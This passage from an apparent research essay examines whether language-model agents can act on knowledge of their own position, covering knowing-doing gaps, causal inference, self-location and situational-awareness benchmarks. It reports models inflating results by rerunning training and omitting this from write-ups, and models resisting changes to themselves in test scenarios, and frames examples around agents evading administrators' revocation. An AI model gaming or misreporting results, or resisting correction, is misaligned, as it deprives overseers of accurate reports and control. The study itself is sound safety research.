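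Even so, the models' beliefs were good enough for them to play much better. In the repeated games, choosing the best response to the internal belief would have raised the expected payoff in about 95 percent of cases. Llama's own choices got it 34.4 percent of the way from random play to perfect play. Best responses to its internal belief would have closed 96.2 percent of the remaining gap, taking it about 97.5 percent of the way. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs would also have beaten their actual play.

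The 95 percent figure compares a best response with the probabilities a model gave to each action, so it doesn't mean that the models chose the wrong action in 95 percent of games. In the example above, a player who chooses B nine times out of ten loses only 0.13 points on average, but would still gain by switching to a best response. The 34.4 percent figure is a better guide to how much the models lost because of the gap.

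Part of the problem was Llama's preference for the letter A. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, the probabilities it gave B were lower and much more scattered. Llama still favored the letter A when the researchers changed the order of the options. Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't reliably raise payoffs.

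Sobotka and colleagues also altered the internal beliefs directly, which had some influence on what the models did, but not much. In the repeated games, the model's choices moved in the expected direction about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In poker, the effect on gpt-oss was close to chance.

Models could also play well without an accurate belief about their opponent. In the hardest version of the opponent-type task, Llama chose the best response 94 percent of the time, even though the opponent's type was harder to recover from Llama's internal activity than in the easier versions. Llama may have reacted directly to the payoffs and past moves. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a system planned using a model of its situation, as strategic awareness requires.

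### Newer models and room to reason

The prompts in the repeated games told the models to reply with only a single letter, so they could not work through the payoffs in writing. Most agents now can, and this seems to make a large difference. Sobotka and colleagues ran the tests that don't require access to a model's internals on newer commercial models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned in writing before they answered. Their stated beliefs were more accurate in almost all the tests, and they mostly lost the preference for particular letters. Claude's reasoning included explicit beliefs about the opponent.

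GPT-5.4 mini, which did not reason in writing, also did much better than the open models in the two-action games. A best response to its stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 percent of those games, but in 28.1 percent of games with three actions. A departmental reorganisation or a simulated nuclear crisis offers far more than three options.

Studies of tool use support the same conclusion. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that models can recognise that they need a tool and still fail to call it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measured how much more often this happened than the reverse, in which a model acts correctly despite a wrong judgment. On tasks that always required a tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons first. The smaller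 difference could mean that the reasoning version rarely fails to act on a correct judgment, or only that the two kinds of mismatch are about equally common.

### Misreading a situation and mishandling it

In the repeated games, the prompt lists every payoff, so a model that can predict its opponent has all the information it needs to choose a move. Agents at work usually have to find out what is happening as well as decide what to do about it. If they fail, the result alone doesn't show whether they misunderstood the situation or chose the wrong response.

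*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests separately whether a model recognizes a problem and whether it acts on it. The model manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Its costs depend on six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and the health of a supplier, which it can infer only from noisy signs in a weekly report. Each week it places an order and explains its reasons, and a second model records which problems the explanation names.

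Deb and Krishnan compared each model's costs with those of two programs. One follows a fixed ordering rule and ignores all the warning signs. The other, the reference program, reads the same reports as the model, calculates the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest action. The score is:

skill = (fixed rule's cost − model's cost) ÷ (fixed rule's cost − reference program's cost)

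In one run, the fixed rule cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's skill was therefore 562 ÷ 2,169, or 0.26. A model that does no better than the fixed rule scores 0, and a negative score means that it did worse. Over fifty simulated scenarios, the results were:

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill | Scenarios in which it beat the fixed rule |
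|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models noticed most of the problems, typically within a week, and the two with the lowest skill noticed them slightly sooner. The models differed mainly in what they did next. In one scenario, DeepSeek correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then fixed its freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units, though it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87 percent of the scenarios in which freight rates spiked, it never fixed its rates, although it mentioned the spikes in its explanations.

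Not every shortage that followed a correct diagnosis should count as a failure to act. All four models ran out of stock more often in the bad weeks they diagnosed than in the ones they missed, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand.

A model can also name a problem without fully understanding it. The reference program has the true odds of each problem starting and ending, while the models get a description in words, so some of their shortfall may come from not knowing how long a blockage tends to last. In another scenario, Claude noticed that the port was congested but counted 104 units in transit as available stock, even though many were stuck behind the congestion. It had no stock left and ordered nothing. This looks more like a failure to combine two facts, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment, than like ignoring a correct belief. An agent could similarly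 notice that an administrator had become suspicious without working out what that meant for a request it had already sent.

### Whether the gap is permanent

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) accepts that chatbots have knowledge, because their answers often reflect how the world is, but argues that they don't base their behaviour on it. Broersen considers this disconnect a fundamental limitation that more data and training won't fix, because the core technique for training language models can't connect knowledge to behaviour. Broersen adds that the methods developers use to make chatbots behave ethically don't fix the disconnect either and may make it worse.

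A description of Pangolin made a model answer in German, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of this claim, that chatbots never base their behaviour on what they know. The gap between what models know and what they do also varies a great deal between models, and shrinks when they reason in writing. The evidence on whether training can narrow it is less direct. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to do so by training small models to draft a plan before searching scientific papers. Their 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as a 32-billion-parameter one on a score that rewards both correct answers and taking fewer steps, but the score doesn't measure how often the model acted on correct reasoning.

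Developers can also use ordinary software to work around the gap between what a model knows and what it does. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that prompts the model and calls external tools. In the button game, the model could write the scoring rule as a short program, and the harness could run it and press whichever button the program returned. The agent would then act on the model's reasoning, even though the model itself would be no better at following it.

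Broersen could reply that a model can close the gap on a test without its knowledge guiding its behaviour. Training might teach it separately to give the right answers and to take the right actions, so that the two match only on the kinds of task it was trained on. A better test is to change what a model knows and see whether its actions change in a task it wasn't trained for.

For example, researchers could train two copies of a model on invented trade articles. Both copies would read that a computing supplier called Tollan belongs to the Merrick group. In articles that don't mention Tollan, one copy would read that Merrick's companies match any written quote from a rival, while the other would read that they drop customers who mention rivals. Each copy would then have to buy computing time from Tollan, with none of the articles in its prompt.

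The researchers would use separate runs to ask who owns Tollan, how Merrick's companies treat rival quotes, and how Tollan would react to one, so that the questions don't give the agent ideas. A copy that knew both facts but predicted Tollan's reaction wrongly would have failed to combine them. One that predicted the reaction correctly but made the wrong request would have a knowing-doing gap.

The researchers could then give both copies reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks, such as managing stock, and repeat the test with a new supplier. If the copies acted on their different forecasts more reliably, training would have strengthened a general connection between knowledge and action, and Broersen would be wrong. If they improved only after practising negotiation, that would favour Broersen's view, though it would not prove the limit is permanent. The researchers should run the test with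 and without written reasoning, and record how often the agent mentions Tollan's owner without being asked.

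## Whether reading about actions teaches the effects of one's own

A model can know a fact, act on it and still go wrong if the fact is about other people's actions. Most political writing records what happened after rulers, ministers and managers took the actions they chose. An agent needs to know what would happen if *it* took the same actions, and the outcome may be quite different.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that distinguishes observing something from making it happen. P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of outcome *y* when we observe *x*. P(*y* | do(*x*)) is the probability of *y* if someone intervenes to make *x* happen, whatever would otherwise have decided it. For example, a shop can't predict from sales records alone what will happen if it doubles its price, because it may have raised prices before under different market conditions. In *Theoretical Impediments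 to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argued that we cannot answer such questions by passive observation, "regardless of how big the data".

Suppose a chronicle covers 1,000 rulers, half of them strong and half weak. Some make demands of their neighbours, and a ruler counts as successful if they keep the throne for ten years.

| Rulers | Number | Succeeded |
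|---|---|---|
| Strong, made demands | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Strong, made no demands | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Weak, made demands | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Weak, made no demands | 400 | 160 (40%) |

Of the 500 rulers who made demands, 390 (78 percent) succeeded, compared with 250 (50 percent) of the 500 who made none. The demands did not cause this difference. Strong rulers did equally well with or without them, and weak rulers did worse when they made them. The rulers who made demands succeeded more often because 80 percent of them were already strong. Strength is a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the action and the outcome.

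To find the effect of making demands, we have to weight strong and weak rulers by their share of all rulers, rather than their share of those who made demands:

- P(success | demand) = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%
- P(success | do(demand)) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%
- P(success | do(no demand)) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

A strong ruler loses nothing by copying the successful rulers in the chronicle. A weak ruler who copies them expects the chance of success to rise from 50 to 78 percent, but it actually falls from 40 to 30 percent. An agent whose login an administrator can revoke at any time is probably more like the weak ruler.

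### What writing adds to a table of outcomes

A reader who knew how strong each ruler was could do this calculation, but would also have to know whether making demands affects strength. If tribute paid for soldiers, making demands would turn weak rulers into strong ones. The table could be exactly the same, but making demands really would raise the chance of success from 50 to 78 percent. Adding more rulers to the table would not show which explanation was true.

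Historians often say what they think caused an event. They might write that a prince made demands because the army had just won a war, or that the tribute paid for a new garrison. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie 2023), an interview five years after the 2018 paper, Pearl accepted that this matters for language models. He said the proof about observational data had overlooked the possibility that training text "would itself contain causal information", which a model could simply repeat. He still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and could not carry an answer over to another problem with the same structure.

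Historians' causal claims share the chronicle's weakness, because historians usually infer them from events that occurred together. Historical writing also describes many deliberate acts, but these need not be interventions in Pearl's sense. The strong ruler makes the demand deliberately, but partly because of being strong. Accounts of such acts are more useful when they give the actor's reasons, so that a reader can allow for them, or when something irrelevant, such as drawing lots, decided who acted.

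A model that has learned to use evidence from interventions may still ignore it when correlations are also available. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) trained small models on numerical records from invented worlds, then tested them on 50 worlds where, as with the rulers, a hidden factor made the correlation run opposite to the true effect. Models that saw only records of interventions got the effect's direction right in 41 worlds and reversed it in 4. When half the records were ordinary observations, they got it right in 18 and reversed it in 19. Deleting the observations from the prompt, without further training, made most of the answers correct. These models learned from numbers without explanations, so a language model reading prose may do better. But the result suggests that a long log of what other purchasing agents did could mislead an agent that would otherwise judge correctly.

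### Mistaking one's own choice for a clue

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes another error, which a model can make when it chooses actions instead of predicting someone else's. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that all show the expert opening a box and finding the prize, but leave out what the expert knew.

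When the model then has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, interprets this choice as it would the expert's, and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the real chance is one half. Similarly, a model playing a ruler of unknown strength might make a demand and treat it as evidence that the ruler is strong. It would then put its chance of success at 78 percent instead of 60.

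Bad results may not correct the error. In a longer example, an expert chooses repeatedly among five slot machines, picking the best one 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. If the model chooses machine 3 and wins nothing, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, should fall to a third of what they were. But an expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best, so a model that treats its own choice as an expert's also multiplies the odds by six, and they double each time it chooses machine 3 and loses.

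In two of three sample runs, this model settled on a bad machine. To fix this, Ortega and colleagues have the model treat its own past actions as interventions, which means it learns from their results but not from the fact that it chose them. With this change, the model mostly chose the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Training a model to do this is harder. Ortega and colleagues suggested that an expert who knows the hidden facts could follow the model's attempts and show at each step what they would have done. A library of histories can't provide this, because once the model departs from what Augustus did, no text records what Augustus would have done next. They considered it an open problem how to learn the remedy from recordings alone, though feedback from acting may help. The error matters little when the model can observe the hidden facts directly. A purchasing agent that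 can look up its own permissions doesn't need to infer them from what it has just done.

To apply the remedy, a model has to distinguish its own words and actions from everyone else's. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models can do this after post-training. They had five chat models read answers that each of the five had written to the same questions, and measured how widely each model spread its predictions for the next token. Every model was more confident when reading its own text than when reading another model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference, and in the Olmo 3 family the effect first appeared during post-training. However, a model that mistook its own choices for an expert's might also become more confident after reading them. The experiment shows that post-trained models have information they would need to avoid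 the error, but not that they use it for that purpose.

### Learning how to find out

A model that can't learn the effects of its own actions from reading might still learn from reading how to discover them. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested this by training a small network to imitate an expert in invented worlds of five variables, with the links between them changing every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others, then used what it had learned to raise a target variable as far as possible.

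In the training worlds, D never affected E. The network then chose its own actions in worlds where changing D was an important way to raise E. It found the new link through its own experiments and did almost as well as possible. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple rules based on correlation. A follow-up test showed that it couldn't succeed by observing the variables without intervening.

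Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a puzzle in which it had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. After seeing four worked examples in which only two of the three ever mattered, Chinchilla could solve puzzles that depended on the third, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. This is encouraging for what models could learn from history, since historians often explain the events they describe.

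These results are compatible with Ortega and colleagues' argument. Lampinen's expert starts out knowing no more than the learner and makes all its discoveries where the learner can see them, so its later choices don't depend on hidden knowledge. Some political writing is similar, such as a memoir in which a minister floats a small proposal, notes who objects and then drafts a larger one. A memoir in which the minister simply knew whom to trust is more like the recordings of the prize box. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their worlds were small and that models trained by acting will generally develop more robust strategies. Experiments are also riskier in politics than in those worlds, because an administrator might resent being tested.

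Newer models can experiment, but not very reliably. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had fallen. Each agent had about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find a fix. The researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowledge from reading was an unreliable guide. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix 53 percent of the time. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them found one 51 percent of the time. When the output had fallen for two independent reasons, no model succeeded more than 6 percent of the time.

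A separate set of tasks specified which effect to investigate, and nine of 17 models answered at least 96 percent of them correctly. So the models seem much better at interpreting an experiment than at deciding which one to run. Claude Opus 5.5 tested all the relevant controls in the helpful direction in only 44 percent of cases, and misleading correlations could lead it in the wrong direction. GPT-6 Astra did this in 89 percent of cases but often missed the right dose or a second control it needed. Some failures occurred because agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Astra could see the full history, it both fixed the system and explained the fault in 56 percent of cases, up from 41 percent.

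### Predicting what other people's interventions will do

Language models can also predict the results of some interventions without running any experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models without web access the plans for economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers. This is strong evidence that current models have learned more than correlations. Their training data probably includes many reports of earlier trials, in which researchers assigned the treatment at random and so avoided the problem in the rulers example.

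Results are less consistent when models have to imitate the people in a study. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compared simulated participants with real ones in two COVID-19 vaccination campaigns, in rural Ghana and in Sweden. Some models misjudged vaccination rates by as much as 75 percentage points, and the effects they predicted varied erratically in size and direction. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had more success with three foreign-policy experiments. Simulated participants based on GPT-4o reproduced the findings for individuals in all three, and the direction of the effect in five of six comparisons between groups. But the human results dated from 2022, so GPT-4o's training data may have included them.

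Predicting the result of a trial, such as one of cash grants, is also easier than predicting the effects of one's own actions because the result doesn't depend on who forecasts it. Someone predicting the effect of their own demand has to consider how others will respond to it coming from them, which matters a great deal.

### What a capable agent must have learned

If an agent could reliably reach a wide range of goals, that would itself be evidence that it had learned what its actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem to this effect. The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as getting an approval, placing an order and then confirming delivery, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem assumes that:

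- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe its state fully
- the agent has at least two possible actions, and their effects depend only on the current state, with probabilities that don't change over time
- the agent can get from any state to any other by some series of actions
- for every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

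An observer can then recover the effects of the agent's actions from its choices alone. If an action leads to a particular next state with probability *P*, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose an agent can pursue goals with up to 101 sub-goals and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. If an action has a 50 percent chance of leading to some state, the agent's choices must reveal that chance to within 10 percentage points. In the proof, the agent faces goals it can reach in either of two incompatible ways. Its choice shows which way is more likely to succeed, and enough such choices give an estimate of the probabilities. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only pursue immediate outcomes, which can act perfectly without encoding any of this information.

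The recovered probabilities describe the effects of the agent's *own* actions, which a reader of the chronicle doesn't know. But the theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds, and doesn't show that reading could produce one. Richens and colleagues trained the agents in their experiments on records of random actions, which no confounder could have influenced, but very few rulers in the historical record acted at random. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a model of its environment, not that the agent uses the model to plan, as strategic awareness requires.

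A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe, which is more realistic for politics. The original theorem also assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, which fits politics poorly because it rules out permanent losses. A deposed ruler may never regain the throne, and an agent may be unable to undo its own deletion.

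## Whether a model can apply the knowledge to its own position

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, hoping to warn the shopper whose sack was leaking. The trail grew thicker with each lap of the aisle, until he realised that the leaking sack was his own and stopped to deal with it. He had already believed, correctly, that somebody with a torn sack was making a mess, but learning more about that person would not have made him stop unless he realised that he was that person.

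An agent could likewise correctly predict what would happen if the holder of a certain login raised the spending limit, without realising that the login is its own.

Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is. Two lost campers can believe everything in the same guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may sit in his office until he realises that it is noon *now*. Like the guidebook, a language model's training text can be accurate and detailed without identifying the model's own position.

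*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) discusses another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens could read his own biography and a full description of the library without discovering that he is Lingens or which aisle he is in. Lewis argues that Lingens needs to ascribe a property to himself, such as being on the sixth floor, rather than learn another fact about the world. In a more extreme case, two gods know every fact about their world, including that one lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god it is.

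Lingens is better off than the gods because he can look around. If the books convince him that Lingens is the only person facing a particular row of shelves, and he sees that row in front of him, he can work out who he is. A model can get similar information from its prompt and the results of its tool calls. On Lewis's account, a model could not learn its own position from pretraining text alone, however much it read, but a model that has read enough might need very little else to work it out.

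### Whether an agent needs the word "I"

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that action requires first-person beliefs. Suppose François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that ducking under a table would save François. They think these beliefs and this desire would explain why he ducks, and that the further belief "I am François" would add nothing essential.

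One way this could work is through an "action inventory", a list of the things a person is able to do. The person forms many intentions about what various people should do, but an intention leads to action only if it matches something in the inventory. Cappelen and Dever offer this to prove that such action is possible, not to describe how people really act. In another example, an absent-minded chief executive just says "Beer!" and his assistants work out where he is and where the beer is.

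AI agents are in some ways like this executive. If a model writes "agent 5 submits the order", the software around it can submit the order from agent 5's account, whether or not the model can identify itself as agent 5.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Inessential Indexical*, the book in which Cappelen and Dever first made their case, objects that someone deliberating compares several actions that are all open to them, so a match with the inventory can't decide between them. It adds that a person who decides to play tennis intends that they themselves play, not just that some particular person does.

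Strategic awareness doesn't require a model to settle this dispute by thinking in the first person. An agent called "agent 5" that planned only by that name could satisfy Carlsmith's definition if its forecasts about agent 5 were accurate and guided its actions. But it would fail if it mistook agent 5 for another program, because it would then leave its own options out of its plans or wait for agent 5 to act.

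### What an agent has to know about itself

To get from "a system with these permissions could do this" to "I could do this", an agent needs several facts that a general understanding of power doesn't include:

| Fact | Why it matters | Where an agent can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it is | It determines which published descriptions of models apply | Mostly post-training or the prompt |
| Its tools and permissions | They determine what it can do now and what it must request | The prompt lists them; exploration shows what the login really allows |
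| Its memory between sessions | A favour or a plan may not outlast the job | The prompt, or notes from an earlier session |
| Other copies of it | They may continue its work or undo it | The prompt, logs and shared files; pretraining supplies only the general fact that operators can run copies |
| Who oversees it | Somebody can approve its requests or revoke its login | Post-training for general rules; the prompt or approval records for names |
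| The date | It affects deadlines and shows how old the model's knowledge is | The prompt or a system clock |
| Whether the setting is real | It determines whether actions have real consequences | Clues from exploration, interpreted using what pretraining taught it about tests |

Pretraining teaches a model least about the facts specific to a particular job, and much of what it teaches about models is out of date. People write most articles about a model after its pretraining has ended, so what it reads about models mostly describes earlier ones, some of which had no tools or lasting memory. Perry illustrates outdated beliefs with Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years still believing he is a young man. A model that applied old descriptions to itself might likewise assume it would forget today's work, even if its operator had given it a permanent notebook.

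Some general facts stay true for longer. Operators could copy, monitor and shut down older models, and they can still do this to current ones. Post-training is more up to date, and a model can learn its name and its developer's rules from it. But post-training usually ends before anyone has decided which job the model will do, so a model working as a purchasing agent can't learn from it that its spending limit is $200.

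*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) therefore proposes an agent design that keeps these facts outside the model. Before acting, the agent would consult a record of itself containing signed documents that establish its identity and permissions, a registry of its tools, and estimates of its abilities based on earlier tasks. It would not accept a statement about itself merely because the language model had produced it.

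### Testing what models know about themselves

The best-known test is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that it has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), models must, among other tasks, report facts about themselves, recognise text they wrote, identify the setting they are running in, and follow instructions that depend on knowing what they are. The newer benchmark adds tasks in which models predict the result of running themselves, because the dataset has none. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes a more specific test, in which a model must identify its own stage of development from its inputs and from logs.

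A good score on factual questions may be weak evidence that a model can apply the knowledge to its own position. A model can correctly name its developer because post-training taught it to say so, just as Lingens could recite his biography. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that scores on Laine and colleagues' dataset correlate moderately with scores on a general knowledge test. The dataset may therefore partly measure general knowledge.

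Uuk and colleagues reviewed six studies of situational awareness in models released up to mid-2025, and found three with evidence for it and three with evidence against. In the strongest study, by Phuong and colleagues in 2025, the models failed the situational awareness tasks. Uuk and colleagues judged the property "weakly implausible", a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. More generous scoring of the studies could shift the rating to "weakly plausible", while none of the other seven properties they examined changed direction in this way. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the review is a better guide to the weaknesses of the tests than to what current models know. Some models have resisted changes to themselves in artificial scenarios, but Uuk and colleagues consider this only weak evidence of self-preservation.

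*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) treats strategic awareness as the fourth of five levels of situational awareness. The first three are recognising that one is an AI, telling different settings apart, and understanding one's own training, and the fifth is predicting one's own behaviour. Current models are reliable only at the first level and are beginning to reach the second, though the studies cited for this date from 2024. The order of the levels is also questionable, because an agent can work out what it would be unable to do without its login even if it knows nothing about how its developers trained it.

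Studies of self-prediction test whether a model knows something about itself that it couldn't have read. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to have particular behavioural traits, then asked them to describe those traits. Their title reports that models "are aware of their learned behaviors". Binder and colleagues tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, in a paper titled *Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection*. But Uuk and colleagues count Binder's results as evidence against situational awareness, because the ability did not carry over reliably to other cases. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), describes work by Ackerman in which models could sometimes anticipate their own answers and make use of that. These studies suggest that models have some access to their own dispositions, but not enough for a planner to depend on.

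### Predicting one's own success

An agent that knows its exact permissions can still misjudge its abilities. A courtier who understands the court well but overestimates his own charm will ask the king for an office at the wrong moment. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tests whether models can predict which tasks they will succeed at.

In the first experiment, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident on average, but most tended to give higher estimates to tasks they went on to solve than to tasks they failed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two apart, except in the Claude family.

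The second experiment made mistakes costly. A model received nine offers of work in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. If the chance of success is *p*, accepting is worth, on average:

*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = $(2*p* − 1)

If a model estimates its chance of solving a task at 0.7, its expected gain is 40 cents and it should accept. If its real chance is 0.4, it will lose 20 cents on average. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

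Over 512 such sequences, GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many offers it accepted and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious, accepting only about half the time by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, but it did not get better at telling which tasks it could do.

The models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates about themselves, but those estimates were wrong. This is close to the opposite of a knowing-doing gap, because the models did act on their estimates. Telling such a model to think harder about consequences might not help, since it would reason correctly from an inflated estimate.

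In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer programming tasks and gave a new estimate after each tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned in writing did no better than the others.

Barkan and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had no human results for comparison. In the first two experiments, they had to turn off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating whether it would succeed. Newer models may well be better calibrated, but the results give little reason to assume that self-knowledge improves automatically with general ability.

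Memorisation may be part of the problem. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) asked models whether they could do certain tasks, then altered the tasks slightly. The models changed their judgments in more than 45 percent of cases, which suggests that they had often mistaken a familiar solution for general skill. A model that has read hundreds of successful negotiations might similarly overrate its chance of persuading an administrator.

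### When a model's report differs from what it knows

Errors in what a model writes about its own work don't always come from poor self-knowledge. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, but no internet access, to invent a better post-training method. The researchers compared the models' methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

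Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method brought no improvement. Both write-ups overstated the results and the originality of the methods. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better. Sol's write-up omitted the repeated runs, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing.

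In the transcripts, both models recognised that repeating the runs would inflate their scores. Fable described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye think it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. But at least some of the time, the models understood what they were doing and left it out of the write-up. Someone who relied on the write-ups would have overestimated the models' ability as researchers and underestimated how much they knew about their own work. Tests of strategic awareness should therefore rely more on a model's choices than on its descriptions of itself.

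### How much a prompt can supply

People who doubt that self-location is much of an obstacle can point out that an operator could state most of the facts in the table in one paragraph, including which agent the model is ("You are agent 5"). An agent with broad access could find many of the remaining facts by checking the clock, listing its permissions and reading a few logs. Dai and colleagues found that models could recall newly learned facts but rarely combine them. That problem should not arise here, because the facts would be in the model's context instead of its weights.

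This is a strong reply for permissions, overseers and the date. It also means that a poor score on a test without tools may be weak evidence of what the same model could do as an agent. But supplying a fact doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. *SudoBench* (2026) examines this in a fictional consulting firm with fixed rules about who may see or change what. It measures separately whether information about permissions reaches the model and whether the model uses it. The results support using ordinary software to block any forbidden action a program can recognise. They also show that models need further training to stop failing on requests the rules allow.

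Agents can also neglect facts that they could check at any time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but poor awareness of their resources was one of five recurring failures. A simple tool call can show how much time and money is left, so the agents probably had trouble checking these figures or planning around them.

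Other facts are harder to supply. A prompt can't include a model's chance of persuading a particular administrator, because nobody knows it, and the model's own estimate is likely to be too high. An operator can state that the setting is real, but so can a researcher running a test. *SudoBench* assumes that the software gives the model accurate information about its login and capabilities, which a real agent can't always assume. The obstacle therefore seems small for an agent's formal position, such as what its login allows, and larger for what it could actually achieve.

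### Five agents and one login

To test how much of the difficulty comes from missing facts, researchers could run a purchasing agent in a simulated company with five such agents and a shared file describing each one. Agent 5's login lasts all year, for example, while agent 2's expires tonight. As in the test of whether reading is enough, the agent chooses between a one-off exception and a permanently higher limit. Here the higher limit takes longer to get, so it is worth the wait only if the agent's login will last.

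The researchers would compare four versions:

1. The prompt says that the system is agent 5 and that its login lasts all year.
2. The prompt says that it is agent 5, but only the file says how long the login lasts.
3. The prompt gives no number, but the system can find its number with a simple command.
4. The system advises a clerk, whose login lasts all year, on which request to make.

The researchers would also run each version with the login expiring tonight and check whether the choice changes. They would not tell the system to consult the file or find its number.

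If the system advised the clerk well but chose badly in the first version, the cause would not be missing facts, because it had them all. If it chose well in the first version but not the second, it would have trouble finding facts or recognizing itself in a description of agent 5. Researchers could check the log to see whether it had opened the file. If it failed only in the third version, it would have missed a step like the one Perry missed in the supermarket, and adding one sentence to the prompt would fix the problem. If it chose well in all four, a few tool calls would be enough, at least for facts about its login.

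The researchers could test for outdated self-knowledge by giving the agent a notebook that carries over between sessions and seeing whether it still plans as though it will forget everything. They could test its knowledge of its own abilities by letting it either negotiate with a supplier or pay a small fee to have a person do it. If it kept negotiating when its past results showed that the fee would have been cheaper, a fuller description of its permissions would not help.

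## What strategy games and crisis simulations show

In a strategy game, the prompt specifies which country the model leads, what forces it has and what counts as winning, so the model doesn't have to work out its role. It still has to plan over many turns against players who react, so games are a good test of how well a model in an assigned role can use what it has read about power.

### Alliances in Diplomacy

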